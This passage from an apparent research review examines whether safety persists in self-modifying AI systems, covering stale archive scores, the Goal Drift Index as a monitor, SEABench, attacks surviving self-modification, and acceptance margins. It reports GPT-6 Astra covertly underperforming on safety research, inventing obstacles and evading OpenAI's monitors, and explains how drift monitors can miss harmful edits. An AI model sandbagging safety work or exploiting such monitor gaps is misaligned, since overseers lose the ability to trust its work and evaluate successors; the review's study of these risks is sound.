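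Updating the tests was not enough to remove the unsafe programs. In 48 further runs, Zhang and colleagues used search components from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for its archive. These ranked programs by their stored scores, which dated from before the change:

| Scores used to choose the program | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
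|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

Every archive with an unsafe program in use also contained a correct one, so retesting the archive was enough to end the unsafe behaviour before any model wrote a new repair. As a similar precaution, the Red Queen Gödel Machine erases results that depended on an old judge.

The choice of which programs to retest also matters. In a comparison of 72 runs, retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left the same 22 unsafe programs in use at the end. Retesting only the program about to run left none, as measured by the updated tests.

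Unsafe programs can also survive when the tests work perfectly. The toy program's `step` keeps the current version whenever it rejects a candidate, which is safe only if the current version is safe. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases, the tests rejected the current program and both proposed repairs. Keeping the current program left it unsafe in all 14 cases, while returning to the original restored safety in every case.

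The original program was also a better starting point for repairs. After six rounds, three other models had left 14 of the 42 programs unsafe when they edited the failed version, but only one when they worked from the original. This advantage varied by model, and one model repaired its programs from either starting point.

Returning to an old version is safe only if that version passes the current tests. In one experiment, a change to the rules made every stored program invalid, and the system had to pause until a model produced one that passed.

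Systems could still improve under these precautions. In the main study, those that ran the full tests throughout, or returned to an older version that still passed, ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run on average, excluding the cost of testing. The experiments started with a correct program, a written definition of what was allowed, and tests that the agents could not change. A self-modifying system that lacked any one of these might not recover.

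### The Goal Drift Index

Writing a test for every safety property is difficult, so Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect trouble by measuring how far a system's answers move from its first ones. Their Goal Drift Index combines four measurements, each from 0 for no change to 1:

```
GDI = 0.38 × semantic  +  0.29 × distributional
    + 0.21 × structural  +  0.12 × lexical
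```

The semantic part compares the meaning of two answers, using the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. The distributional part compares whole groups of answers in the same way. The structural part covers features such as length and the use of lists, and the lexical part covers word frequencies. The researchers chose the weights to match human judgements about which answers had drifted. The system stops if the index passes 0.44, if quality stops improving, if later versions seem likely to lose earlier gains, or if an answer breaks all of its explicit constraints.

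Sahoo and colleagues let Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 problems up to 20 times:

| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Average GDI | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations in the truthfulness tasks were fabrications. Yet the average index for those tasks was well below the limit and only slightly higher than for the programming tasks, which had no violations. This suggests that the index may not work well as a safety monitor.

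The formula measures only how much has changed, so it can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. Suppose a model rewrites an answer as a long list with different words but the same advice. Its scores might be 0.1 for semantic change, 0.5 for distributional, 1 for structural and 0.6 for lexical. The index would then be 0.47, which is high enough to stop the system. Inserting "not" into a safety instruction could reverse its meaning while leaving all four scores close to zero. The index also uses the first version as its baseline, so it would count correcting an unsafe behavior as drift.

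The experiment cannot show that monitoring helped, because the researchers did not run the same process without it. They argue only that unmonitored systems would probably drift more. Stopping at 0.44 also helps keep the averages low. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of problems on which the process settled (27.5% and about 91%) and for the number of calibration problems (6 and 18).

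The revisions changed neither the model's weights nor its scaffold, so this tested repeated rewriting more than lasting self-modification. The index might still be an easy way to flag new versions that a person should look at, alongside tests of the safety property itself.

### How general the pattern is

Other studies have found similar losses. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that storing experience from harmless tasks made every model tested more likely to comply with harmful requests, both on the web and in simulated households.

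SEABench compares an agent that has modified itself with one that never changed, which is a better comparison group than most benchmarks have. It contains 48 sequences of everyday tasks for a personal assistant, such as preparing for a medical appointment. The agent can change its instructions, memory procedures or tools during the first tasks, and the researchers then freeze it before making the comparison. Das and colleagues tested three recent models and found safety failures after every kind of change, usually along with better performance. Monitoring the agents' written reasoning caught unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

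But SEABench cannot measure how common these failures are, because it keeps only safety tests that the unchanged agent passes, then rewrites them up to five times in search of a version that the changed agent fails. This is a good way to find failures, but it guarantees that the unchanged agent will look safe.

The surveys describe a broad range of risks but little long-term evidence. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracked safety over extended self-modification. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of risk, including changing priorities, contaminated memories and distorted judging. It cautions that much of the related evidence does not show a loss of safety building up over successive changes. Several descendants may also fail in the same way because of a shared cause, without one passing the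 fault to another.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) tested deliberate attacks on Hermes, a self-modifying agent framework. All 40 attacks persisted through self-modification, and the framework's security scanner blocked only one. This is evidence that self-modification can make an attack permanent, but not that an agent becomes less safe without an attacker.

Safety has eroded in enough of these systems that developers should not assume it will persist, but the results don't show that it must erode. Most of the systems accepted changes without testing for safety, so their results provide little evidence about systems that do test for it. When Zhang and colleagues tested permissions before running each program, the programs stayed safe on those tests.

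Passing a test is not a guarantee either, as the three programs that passed the updated tests but failed the independent ones illustrate. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, calculate how much evidence a system needs to accept changes reliably. If it compares at most K candidates in each of T rounds, using m fresh test tasks per round, a candidate's measured improvement should exceed:

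```
√( 2 × ln(K × T / δ) / m )
```

Here δ is the accepted risk of ever making a harmful change, and performance on each task runs from 0 to 1. With 5 candidates in each of 100 rounds and a 5% risk, the margin is about 14 percentage points for 1,000 tasks per round and about 4 points for 10,000. The calculation does not apply if the system has already used the tasks to design its candidates, even if the tasks were secret. Wei and colleagues note that some current systems reuse tests in this way. Like the Statistical Gödel Machine's certificate, the guarantee covers only average performance and would not extend to a new kind of permission.

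### The loop at AI companies

AI companies run a larger version of this loop, in which models help build and test their successors while people decide what to train and release. The safety tests are part of the evaluator, so a model that does poor work when helping to develop or run them can weaken the evaluation of the next model without editing a scoring program.

OpenAI's "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra, which staff had seen abandon working solutions and invent obstacles in safety research. The company gave the model matched coding tasks with different descriptions. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the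 underperformance.

A company could run a before-and-after test here too, by giving each new model matched tasks, describing some as safety research and the rest as ordinary development, and comparing the results with the previous model's. If the new model did worse only on the tasks described as safety research, and the old one had not, then the new model would not have kept the old one's equal effort on safety research. The company could make time for this test by delaying the new model's work on its successor. But because people control the training, even a clear loss would not show what happens when a model chooses its own changes.
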